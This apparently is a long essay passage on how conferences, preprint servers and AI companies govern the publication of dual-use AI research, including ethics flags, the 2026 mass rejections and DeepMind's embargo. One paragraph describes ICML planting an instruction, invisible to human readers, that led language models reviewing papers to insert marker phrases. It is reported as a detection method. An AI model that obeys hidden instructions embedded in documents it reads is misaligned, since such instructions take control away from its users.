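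The most dangerous papers may also be the most acclaimed. Shevlane asked a safety researcher whether the biggest contributions to AI's capabilities, and so the biggest risks, usually came from the papers that win citations and awards. The researcher answered, "Yeah, roughly something like that."

The obvious example is the paper on GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. OpenAI had delayed the preprint because it feared the paper would advance AI capabilities more than safety, and both the company and its critics worried about misuse. The paper went to NeurIPS in 2020, the first year of ethics review, and won a Best Paper award. Shevlane's point is that it would have been strange for a scientific conference to reject it, and no procedure that depends on peer reviewers was going to stop the most important AI paper of the year.

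Risk also builds up across many papers, but reviewers assess one at a time. Backpropagation, the algorithm that researchers use to adjust a neural network during training, appeared in a 1986 paper. Every application of deep learning now relies on it, and no reviewer in 1986 could have listed those applications. The 2020 NeurIPS organisers partly acknowledged this problem when they exempted theoretical papers from the impact statement. Shevlane points out that the same reasoning would exempt most NeurIPS papers, because most are about methods. In 2019, fewer than 20% were classified as applications.

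Authors also avoid saying anything that might annoy a reviewer. One academic told Shevlane that people wrote only about uncontroversial harms, such as climate change and unemployment, because nobody wants to have a paper rejected over an ethical disagreement. A paper submitted to ICLR in 2022 warned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that generally matches or exceeds human intelligence, might escape human control. A reviewer told the authors to address the specific implications of their own paper. They deleted the warning and wrote that they could foresee no negative social impact.

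Ethics reviewers are left mostly with faults that authors can fix by rewriting. A 2021 NeurIPS paper presented a method for identifying chess players from their moves, and implied that it would work on other behaviour, such as how people write. The chairs made acceptance conditional on a fuller discussion of the ethical issues. The authors added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting in which to study the risks of such methods, and NeurIPS accepted the paper. In another case, about steering the output of text generators, the ethics reviewers objected that the paper treated misuse too lightly, not that someone might misuse the method. The authors borrowed a reviewer's wording, and the paper was also accepted.

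### Whether flags change the research

Some might argue that ethics review was always meant to educate, so the number of rejections is the wrong way to judge it. Authors who have to think about misuse for one paper may do better work on the next. Shevlane didn't try to measure this effect, but there is now some evidence on it, which isn't encouraging.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied ICLR, which publishes its reviews. They found 2,498 submissions with ethics flags between 2022 and 2026, with the yearly number rising from 107 to 1,100. They then searched for later public versions of flagged papers that had been withdrawn or rejected, and matched 446 by hand. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and only 76 (17%) had changes to the methods or procedures behind the concern, such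 as an added safety evaluation or tighter control over who could get the data.

If ICLR's flags are like the ones at NeurIPS, a good share were false alarms, and some of the 83% who left their methods unchanged had nothing to fix. The study also leaves out authors who dropped a project because of a flag, and most of the flags weren't specifically about dual use. The review histories are stronger evidence that some authors ignore advice. Nishi and colleagues read 25 of them in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Three of the 25 authors accepted invitations to be interviewed, and one of them compared peer review to a "coin flip".

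When a flagged paper is rejected and resubmitted to another conference, its new reviewers probably don't know about the flag. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because doing so could reveal who wrote it. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors disclose past flags confidentially to the next conference, which could pass the concern to an independent ethics reviewer. This seems sensible and easy to do, although it would also pass on false alarms.

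### The mass rejections of 2026

Shevlane thought a conference could not reject large numbers of papers on ethical grounds without an outcry. In 2026, two conferences did reject large numbers of papers, but for a different kind of offence.

ICML let its reviewers choose between two policies on large language models. One allowed them to use a model to help understand a paper and polish a review, and the other prohibited models entirely. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one. In March, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers had agreed to the strict policy and then broken it in 795 reviews.

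Most papers submitted to ICML must have an author who reviews other submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026), and 398 of the offenders were reviewing to meet this requirement for 497 papers. ICML rejected all 497, about 2% of submissions. The NeurIPS main track rejected roughly a hundredth as many on ethical grounds in 2020 and 2021 combined. The ICML chairs did not judge the quality of the papers or the reviews.

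They could do this because they had very good evidence. ICML had put an instruction in each paper, invisible to human readers, that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person then checked every suspicious review. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They admit the trick was easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless offenders. Some of the people it caught wrote in to accept responsibility.

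NeurIPS went further in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The rules required authors to write the papers substantially themselves, using AI only for light editing, and to attest that they had. The track's chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and rejected 178 of them (18.4%), according to the track's report (NeurIPS, 2026). They rejected 77 of these on the detector's score alone and the rest on the score plus supporting evidence, such as an author's claim to have used no AI at all.

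Another 123 papers fell into a doubtful range. The chairs gave their authors until 15 June to produce a version history showing that the ideas were in place before any AI edited the text. Papers without one would be rejected. The evidence was weaker than ICML's, since a detector's score is only a statistical judgement and the chairs tested their own use of the detector on just ten text samples. They still put the burden of proof on authors, because reviewers could not be expected to distinguish responsible AI use from irresponsible use.

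Other rules about conduct have become just as strict. ICLR rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it. ICML may reject all of an author's submissions if the author spreads one idea thinly across many papers. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers keep a list of people who have broken the rules and may share it with other conferences and journals. An ethics flag on a paper, by contrast, usually disappears when the paper goes to another venue.

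So Shevlane was probably wrong about harshness itself. Conferences will reject hundreds of papers regardless of merit when they have a clear rule that people accepted in advance and a way to detect breaches. Ethics review of dual-use research has neither. A reviewer who wants to reject a paper because it might help criminals has to predict the harm, defend that prediction to colleagues who disagree, and explain why this paper is worse than the hundreds like it.

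### Rules that a conference could enforce

Some dual-use rules would be much easier to enforce than others. The table compares three from the NeurIPS code with the two rules that conferences enforced in 2026. The last column is a judgement about what would be practical.

| Rule | What the chairs must establish | Can they? |
|---|---|---|
| No language models in reviews, for reviewers who agreed to this (ICML) | Whether the planted phrases appear | Yes, if the reviewer was careless |
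| Position papers substantially written by people (NeurIPS) | How much of the text looks AI-written to a detector | Usually, with some doubtful cases |
| Security flaws disclosed through the owner's procedures (NeurIPS) | Whether and when the authors told the owner | Yes, from the correspondence |
| No research whose primary goal is more lethal weapons (NeurIPS) | What the authors were aiming at | Only if the paper gives it away |
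| Safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse (NeurIPS) | Whether the risk is high | Reviewers would often disagree |

The rule on security flaws is the best candidate. It addresses a real problem, since Bengio and colleagues listed poor disclosure of such flaws among the common problems of 2021. ACL's ethics committee already recommends that researchers who find a weakness in a company's language model tell the company before they publish and give it a chance to respond. A conference could make this a condition of submission without having to predict a paper's effects on society. It could ask for proof, much as the position-paper chairs asked for version histories.

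Such a rule would miss many risky papers, because it works only for flaws whose owner can repair them. A general method for training more capable models has no such owner, so the GPT-3 paper would have passed easily.

It would also have to work before the paper arrived, by giving authors a reason to contact the company while they still wanted the conference to accept their paper. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to intervene even sooner, by asking for a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their experiments. The H5N1 board reached much the same conclusion about biology. Rejecting a finished paper does little to hide it, because NeurIPS accepts submissions already online as preprints and ICLR publishes all submissions, including those it rejects.

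## Do open preprints take the decision away from reviewers?

Open preprints take the decision to release a method away from reviewers when authors post a paper before reviewers have ruled on it, as AI researchers often do. A rejection still denies the authors a conference paper, but it can't keep the method from anyone, because it has already been online for months.

Two famous NeurIPS papers show the sequence. One, published by Google researchers in 2017, introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The other, published by OpenAI in 2020, described GPT-3.

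| Step | Transformer paper, 2017 | GPT-3 paper, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for submission | 19 May | 5 June |
| Preprint on arXiv | 12 June | 28 May |
| Code or model | 19 June, in a free software library | 11 June, as a service for selected users |
| Decision | Early September | Late September |
| Conference | December | December |

The transformer preprint was public for about 12 weeks before the reviewers' decision, and the GPT-3 preprint for about 17. If reviewers had rejected the transformer paper because it might help people mass-produce propaganda, propagandists could already have read it and downloaded Google's code. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so OpenAI, not the reviewers, could still control who used the model. Even today's ethics reviewers, who do their main round in July, would have seen both papers only after they were public.

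Most papers get far less attention, but *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, a review of the arguments for and against preprints, notes that quick posting on arXiv is the norm in computer science. Some authors do wait for the reviewers' decision before posting. A rejection from NeurIPS can keep their work private for longer, unless they post it anyway.

### The rule that made authors wait

Medical journals used to have a rule that prevented this. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, the editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that it would not publish findings that had already appeared elsewhere, and several other journals did the same. The Ingelfinger rule was meant to stop authors from publishing the same work twice, not to prevent misuse. The journal later defended it as a way to discourage scientists from talking to reporters before peer review, though some critics thought its real purpose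 was to protect the journal's income.

Whatever the motive, the rule gave editors control over timing. An author who wanted the journal's prestige could not publish the manuscript elsewhere until the editors decided, so a rejection could keep the work from most readers until another journal published it.

AI conferences don't ask this of authors. Between 2018 and early 2024, ACL had a weak version of the rule, which barred authors from posting a preprint from a month before the deadline until the decision. ACL wanted to keep reviewers from learning who had written a paper, and authors could avoid the rule by posting earlier.

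Journals have largely given up the Ingelfinger rule as well. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* reports that most publishers now allow some form of preprinting. At least 144 journals take manuscripts directly from the health research server medRxiv or help authors post new submissions there. So biology and medicine have made much the same change as AI.

A conference that brought the rule back on its own would probably lose papers to its rivals, much as the *Physical Review* could not hold back fission research while *Nature* was printing it. If all the big conferences brought it back together, they would delay thousands of harmless papers by several months to catch a few risky ones. Companies that don't need conference papers could still ignore the rule.

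### What preprint servers check

Preprint servers can still act in time if conference reviewers come too late. arXiv moderates every paper before making it public, so it meets the first two conditions for leverage, reach and timing, better than any AI conference.

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subject. They check that a paper is in the right category and is likely to interest professional researchers. According to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators*, these checks are quick, and if a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the server posts it. arXiv's published reasons for declining a paper include plagiarism, a lack of original research, poor presentation and offensive images, but not potential for misuse.

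The list only gives examples, and arXiv reserves the right to decline anything. A moderator who came across instructions for a serious attack could presumably reject the paper, but the published policy doesn't require moderators to look for such instructions. arXiv treats announced papers as part of the permanent record. It may withdraw a paper that breaks its policies, but it considers removal requests only from submitters who had no legal right to grant the licence.

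The main biology preprint server, bioRxiv, screens submissions for potential harm. bioRxiv (2022) describes two stages of screening, which together usually take a day or two. Staff first check that the manuscript is a research paper and run plagiarism-detection software. Volunteer scientists who lead their own research groups then consider whether it is biology and whether posting it could harm the public. If they are worried, the staff discuss it further, sometimes with the founders or outside advisers. About 5% of submissions fail to meet bioRxiv's criteria, but that figure includes failures unrelated to harm.

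At medRxiv (2022), clinicians and other health professionals ask the same question about harm, and the server's guidance for authors mentions dual-use research of concern. The server can screen for dangerous content only in English, so it doesn't accept papers in other languages.

The servers have used this power. In *Pandemic preprints* (The BMJ, 2021), medRxiv's founders, two of whom also founded bioRxiv, wrote that they had declined work on pathogens that might cause pandemics. They made an exception for the Covid-19 virus during the pandemic because many laboratories were studying it and they wanted news of its variants to spread quickly. They still screened those papers for dual-use concerns and continued to refuse such work on other pathogens.

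The founders recommend that declined papers go through peer review at a journal instead. This is sensible advice for a paper that wrongly links a vaccine to an illness, because experts may spot the mistake. A dual-use paper is usually dangerous because it is correct, so ordinary peer review would make it more credible without making it safer. Peer review helps only if the journal also considers misuse, as some do. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, allows the publisher to order a review of the dual-use risk and to decline a paper whose risks outweigh its benefits.

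### How much gets through

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for sensitive material among papers that bioRxiv had already posted. They used only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous pathogens and toxins, laboratory techniques and policy terms narrowed the set to 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

They gave the 1,000 most recent of those to GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, which scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered recognised types of dual-use research, such as making a pathogen more virulent, three covered pandemic potential, and five covered practical details such as production methods. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. They flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

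The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, or 23% of a sample already selected by keyword. If the same rate held for all 2,361 papers, the model would flag about 1% of the bioRxiv preprints.

Human experts did not check these flags on a large scale. Instead, the team used two control groups, scoring 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had not selected and 500 random arXiv papers. Both groups averaged almost zero, so the method can distinguish work on dangerous pathogens from unrelated research. The controls don't test whether it can distinguish dangerous virology from safe virology, which is much harder.

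There are reasons to doubt GPT-4.1's scores. A second language model gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's repeat runs agreed well enough for exploratory conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria, and met the usual standard for reliable conclusions on none. A paper can also get a 3 on indirect evidence. Under the model's instructions, for example, an experiment using ferrets to study transmission implies a test of airborne spread.

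Sharma and colleagues don't argue that the flagged papers are dangerous or that their authors were negligent. A flag shows that an abstract mentions a sensitive subject in some detail, not that a reader could use it to cause harm. It also doesn't prove that bioRxiv's screeners made a mistake, since they may have noticed the same details and decided the research was worth sharing. One of the study's examples, on a bat coronavirus, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *PLoS Pathogens*, so the journal's reviewers let it through too.

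The method looks more useful for deciding which papers a specialist should read. Reading 1% of submissions closely is manageable, and a server could do it before posting them. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that servers let authors declare dual-use content with a checkbox, which would be easy to add but would miss papers whose authors don't recognise the risk.

### arXiv's year of new restrictions

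arXiv can be strict when it wants to be. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. It doesn't have the resources for in-depth quality checks, The Decoder reports, so it decided to rely on other people's. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where previously an academic email address had been enough, according to Gault (2026).

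In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. The moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, said that after the ban, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them (Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026)).

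Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version in July. He told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift the requirement after three papers.

Even the milder version reverses the usual order for these authors, so that reviewers decide before the preprint is posted. A conference would need that order to keep a risky paper from readers. arXiv has shown that a preprint server can impose it, at least on its own site.

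arXiv is doing so because it has too many papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that month.

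### Why arXiv polices quality and not misuse

The number of papers is part of the explanation. A few hundred volunteers can't study 40,000 submissions a month for possible misuse when they are struggling to remove the ones nobody has read. The engineering server engrXiv has had similar trouble, declining roughly half of its submissions after AI-written papers surged in 2025. bioRxiv and medRxiv had not had such a surge by October 2026, according to openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026). If one comes, their volunteers may have less time to think about public harm.

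But volume can't be the whole explanation, because arXiv could ask an extra question about a small number of papers, picking them out by keyword much as Sharma and colleagues did. It would first need to know what to search for. bioRxiv can single out work on particular pathogens, helped by lists and definitions the American government has published, but AI has no equivalent list. A search for "jailbreak", a trick that gets around a chatbot's safety rules, would find plenty of papers, many by people trying to fix the problem, but would miss a general method that makes all models cheaper to train, including models trained by criminals.

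Careless writing is also much easier to prove than a risk of misuse. A moderator can look up a reference and find that it doesn't exist, and the author can hardly argue. ICML's planted phrases worked for the same reason. But moderators have as much trouble predicting harm as conference reviewers do, and an expert in machine translation may know very little about fraud.

Some researchers also question arXiv's right to make these decisions. Most agree that fake references are bad, yet some thought a year's ban too harsh for a first offence. The October limit on submissions also annoyed people. Avasthi (2026) argues that once a server decides which work is ready to share, authors lose the freedom that made preprints valuable. Avasthi also notes that the limit counts only the person who submits, so members of a group producing junk can take turns submitting. A rule against sound but risky papers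 would cause far more irritation than a limit on numbers, especially if volunteers applied it in private and gave no reasons.

Money and better software could reduce the workload, and arXiv could recruit security specialists. The lack of an agreed definition of a dangerous AI paper is a bigger obstacle, and it also weakens the case for letting arXiv decide. Its moderators would have to make up their own rules, while bioRxiv's screeners can cite rules that governments, funders and biologists spent years arguing over.

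The case for a narrow rule is stronger. A disclosure rule for security flaws would suit arXiv as well as conferences. arXiv could briefly hold a paper if its authors hadn't told the software's owner about the flaw. It could apply the rule before publication, which no conference can do for a paper that is already on arXiv.

Authors could still publish elsewhere if arXiv refused a paper. OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper on its own website and never put it on arXiv. To prevent this, other sites, including GitHub and company blogs, would have to agree not to host papers that arXiv had refused, and such an agreement is hard to imagine. A refusal by arXiv would mostly affect researchers who rely on it to get noticed.

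### Do careers give reviewers their power back?

One could reply that conferences can discourage risky preprints without being able to keep a paper secret, because researchers want conference papers on their CVs. They will hesitate to post a risky preprint if a conference might reject the paper because of it.

This is true for many students and academics, but less so than it used to be. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that in computer science and AI, a complete paper on arXiv can now confer status by itself. People list preprints in job applications, and other researchers cite them. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers posted a preprint claiming that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. It had 1,183 citations by the following January, according to *Preprinting in AI Ethics*. A rejection would hardly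 have harmed the researchers' reputations.

The threat is also weak because conferences rarely carry it out over misuse and authors can submit the same paper to another conference. It would work better if conferences tied it to something authors had to do before posting, such as telling a software owner about a flaw. Authors would know the rule when they decided whether to upload, and the preprint's date would be evidence against anyone who broke it. This would partly restore the Ingelfinger rule for the few papers where a delay is useful.

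### Does quick criticism make preprints safer?

Defenders of preprints also say that openness exposes bad work to thousands of readers instead of three or four reviewers. Their best-known example is from physics, where a group posted a preprint in 2023 claiming to have found a room-temperature superconductor. Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, and within a couple of weeks several preprints seemed to have debunked the claim.

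*Preprinting in AI Ethics* gives this example but says most preprints are unlikely to get meaningful scrutiny. That must be right, given 42,000 submissions a month. The critics in the superconductor case also wanted to know whether the claim was true. If the preprint had described a new way to break into computers, the same rush to replicate it would have produced several working copies of the attack.

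Criticism can still help when someone can act on it. A software company that reads about a flaw can repair it, and a bank can warn its customers about a new kind of voice fraud. Readers can also shame a field into changing its habits, as Twitter critics did with NeurIPS in 2019. But NeurIPS had already accepted the papers they complained about, and anyone could still use the methods.

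## When companies lead the research, who controls publication?

An employer can stop a paper before it reaches arXiv or NeurIPS. Google's researchers posted the transformer paper in 2017 before any conference reviewer had ruled on it, but they had their employer's permission. In 2025 a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ..." as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

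### How much of the field companies lead

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies and universities built another five together, and universities built only one alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or many citations, so the list isn't a full census.

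Companies also own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In another Epoch AI dataset, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that organisations other than the top laboratories still use much of that power, but OpenAI and Anthropic increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole in 2025.

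Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, and companies produced about 11%. Stanford HAI attributes 19 of the 100 most-cited papers from 2022 to industry, but only six of the 100 from 2024. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that companies now keep research private that they might once have shared. But the drop in highly cited papers is weak evidence that they are hiding their best work. Recent papers are still collecting citations, and the count of six must leave out joint work with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers.

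Most AI papers still come from people who need conferences and preprint servers, but a few companies control most of the leading models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

### Why academic levers don't bind a company

American rules on risky biology research are effective mainly because university laboratories need federal money. A company that pays for research out of its own revenue has no grant to lose. Crootof suggested in 2019 that funders could require a thorough risk assessment before awarding a grant, which would be reasonable but would miss nearly all the notable models. Crootof's other suggestions could affect companies. Governments could require the same assessment in their contracts, offer tax incentives, or make developers liable for harm. But all of these require government action, and a company could avoid the contract requirement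 by declining the contract.

University review boards are even less help. In the United States, these boards protect people who take part in experiments, and the federal regulation they follow, the Common Rule, mainly covers research that the government conducts or funds. A company testing a chatbot with its own money usually falls outside it. Under the rule, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A board could therefore stop a professor from deceiving volunteers in a study of scam messages, but it wouldn't be expected to consider how scammers might use the results.

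Conferences have some influence over academics because academics need publications. Researchers at companies want conference papers too, because they may need them for their next job, but their employer can do without them. It can announce a result on its own website or put it straight into a product. If NeurIPS rejects a company's paper, that mostly hurts the authors, who may have had little say in whether the company released the work.

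### The employer's own power

Shevlane drew a more hopeful conclusion in 2022, writing that industry laboratories had "the strongest power over publication" in AI research. A laboratory handles only its own papers, but it has more control over them than a conference does because it employs the researchers. A conference handles papers from the whole field and can't reject many of them without a revolt. One of Shevlane's interviewees thought a company could fairly call obeying its decisions about publication "the least you can do" when it pays a researcher $200,000 a year.

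Employers meet the four conditions for leverage better than any conference or preprint server. Managers know about a big project from the start because they have to approve the computing power. They can refuse permission to publish before anyone outside the company has a copy. They can question the people who built the model, who know more about it than an outside reviewer could learn from an eight-page paper. If managers refuse, the work stays inside the company unless somebody breaks a contract or another group repeats it.

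Laboratories can also deal with the slow build-up of capability across many papers, which peer reviewers can't. A laboratory can delay all its papers without proving that any particular one is dangerous. Shevlane suggests that holding back every paper for a year might look arbitrary but fit the way AI risk emerges better than case-by-case judgement, although it wouldn't be enough alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that worries about AI catastrophe, went further in 2018 by making its research "non-disclosed by default".

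If this is right, the rise of corporate research has strengthened institutional control over publication. I think the evidence supports the view that employers have more power over what is published, but they may not use it to prevent misuse.

### What happened at DeepMind

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The public knows the rules only from these scientists' accounts and the company's replies.

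DeepMind researchers need several approvals to publish a paper, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Managers can hold a paper for six months if they consider it "strategic", a label they reportedly applied to work on generative AI, or refuse permission altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says they refused permission for papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and for comparisons that made Gemini look bad. According to a blog post by Berkowitz, the company says it tells researchers early which work they will be able to publish, so that they don't waste their effort.

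In one dispute over security research, DeepMind reportedly blocked work on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems because publishing it might seem "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as the rival concerned. VT News' *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls* relays the counterclaim that DeepMind does publish security findings, under a responsible disclosure policy.

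Both accounts could be true, since a laboratory might publish most of its security papers and still block one. But the difference matters to users. Under coordinated disclosure, OpenAI would hear about the flaw and repair it before the paper was published. If DeepMind blocked the paper to avoid a quarrel, readers would never learn about the flaw, and OpenAI might not either.

DeepMind defended its policy by saying that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and must balance research against strategic and competitive interests. In these accounts, neither the scientists nor the company gives misuse as the reason for the embargo, but it may delay some misuse anyway. The transformer paper would probably have counted as strategic, and it describes the kind of general method that ethics reviewers approve with little scrutiny. But managers who decide which papers to delay by their value to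 competitors will miss a paper that is useful only to criminals. A new voice-cloning method might pass if Google had no plans to sell it. The embargo also ends after six months, whether or not anyone has prepared for the consequences of publication.

Some critics exaggerated the effect of DeepMind's new rules. The reported embargo covers strategic work on generative AI, but Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and millions of researchers have used it. Giving biologists such a tool doesn't obviously help a rival chatbot.

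One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left DeepMind because of its publication restrictions. Gregory Breit's committee faced the same problem in 1940 and promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. None of the accounts of DeepMind's rules mentions a similar promise, so an author whose paper is under embargo could lose credit to a competitor.

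In principle, the threat of resignations limits what an employer can do. DeepMind has lost many researchers, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company's focus on products has made it less attractive to academics. But the staff who spoke to Fortune gave several reasons for the departures, including better pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. People who move to those two companies can't expect much more openness. Stanford HAI lists both, along with Google, among the developers that no longer disclose the training code or size of their most resource-intensive models.

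There appears to be no public account of the embargo changing since 2025, but DeepMind's management has changed. According to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Demis Hassabis, who led the laboratory when it introduced the rules, now advises on strategy, and Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the laboratory. Google also decided in 2026 to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access and independence. If it does, the people making publication decisions may know less about the risks.

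### Anthropic and Z.ai

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a comparable account of how it reviews its own researchers' papers, so outsiders have to judge by what the companies release. Anthropic described Mythos's dangerous capabilities in some detail but let only selected partners use the model. Under DeepMind's embargo, by contrast, readers don't even learn that a paper exists.

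Z.ai, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on an index of cyber capabilities, about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Before release, Z.ai had as much control over GLM-5.3 as Anthropic had over Mythos. Its managers chose to give up that control, and they can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

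Anthropic and Z.ai both had an employer's power to decide what to publish, but Anthropic restricted a model with strong hacking abilities and Z.ai published one. That power doesn't amount to a publication norm if each employer decides differently. Anthropic can't make rules for Z.ai, just as the *Physical Review* couldn't make them for physicists in Paris.

### Safety or commercial advantage?

A company that keeps quiet about a discovery may be protecting the public, its profits, or both. Crootof calls this the pretext problem. The problem is harder in AI than it was in nuclear physics because Szilard had no product to sell.

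DeepMind's history shows how easily people can misread a laboratory's silence. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, an outsider's online post written after the release of GPT-4, praised DeepMind for drawing less attention to its achievements. The writer thought there was a "very solid chance" that DeepMind was deliberately avoiding making powerful AI look exciting, and suspected that this hurt its position in the race. Two years later, DeepMind's own scientists described tighter secrecy as a way to protect that position. The writer may still have been right about the earlier period, but outsiders had no way to tell.

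Companies also attract suspicion when they publish candidly about risks. In April 2025, DeepMind published a long paper on how advanced AI might go wrong. Clark (2025), who co-founded Anthropic, commended the laboratory in *Import AI 407* for its honesty about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. He added that some people regard all this talk of danger as "galaxy brained marketing".

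Outsiders can do a little better than guess, because the two motives don't always recommend the same thing. The reasons below are illustrative.

| What a laboratory might withhold | Safety reason | Business reason |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper training method | Criminals could use it to train models | Rivals could catch up |
| A model's weights | Users could remove the safeguards | Customers could stop paying |
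| A rival's security flaw, before repair | Attackers could exploit it | Publishing could start a quarrel |
| The same flaw, after repair | Usually weak | Publishing could start a quarrel |
| A test on which its own model does badly | Weak, unless the test reveals a method of attack | Customers could go elsewhere |

Outsiders cannot infer a company's motive from its decision to withhold a training method or a set of weights. They can infer a good deal when it withholds a poor test result, so the reported treatment of unflattering comparisons with Gemini is more damaging to DeepMind than the embargo.

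Crootof replies that a laboratory can disclose its reasons for secrecy and what a system does without revealing the method. If the reasons "don't pass the laugh test", others can criticise the laboratory in public, and the debate will help the field work out its norms.

Mythos supports this reply almost as well as any case could, because outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about software flaws as the repairs came out. Those checks can show that there was a good reason to restrict the model, but not that Anthropic restricted it for that reason. The company's motive may not matter much for a single decision, since bank customers are equally safe either way. It matters more for predicting what the company will do when safety costs it money.

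A decision that costs a company money is better evidence of its motives than one that doesn't. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a new model, Astra, because hackers might use it to outpace defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies make money by selling access to models, so a delay normally means lost sales, whereas withholding a research paper costs very little and may help the business. The delay doesn't prove good intentions, since warning that a model is too powerful to release is also good publicity, but it is harder to attribute to commercial interest than a research embargo is.

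Crootof's reply works less well for general methods. If a laboratory announced that it had cut the cost of training by 90% but wouldn't say how, its competitors would know that such a cut was possible and start looking for a way to do it. The laboratory could avoid this by describing its work only vaguely, but then nobody could judge whether its reasons for withholding the method were good.

Critics can't challenge a laboratory's reasons for withholding research if the laboratory never states them, and DeepMind's embargo became public only because staff talked to a newspaper. Companies could easily fix part of this problem by publishing how many papers they delayed or refused each year, and whether the main concern was misuse, competition or something else. They might still mislabel some refusals, but they would have to give false answers to a direct question, which is riskier than staying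 silent.

### Findings that embarrass the company

An employer with full control over publication can withhold information the public needs, particularly evidence that its own products are unsafe. Most people who discuss publication norms assume that the danger lies in releasing too much.

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 is a mild example. The company released the model as a public preview and advertised its lead over competitors on standard tests, then published a six-page safety document three weeks later. Fortune (2025) reports that British lawmakers complained that the document lacked any substantive detail about outside testing and that Google wouldn't confirm whether government agencies had taken part. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" because Google had promised more at an AI summit. Google DeepMind stood by its approach.

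DeepMind's contracts may discourage staff from filling such gaps themselves. Many employees in London had to accept a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, to take the job. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that dozens of them joined an internal discussion about the clause. One said that even if Google couldn't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google says it doesn't apply the clause to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want it to change the old contracts too. A clause like this could also stop an employee from telling anyone that publication review had blocked a safety paper.

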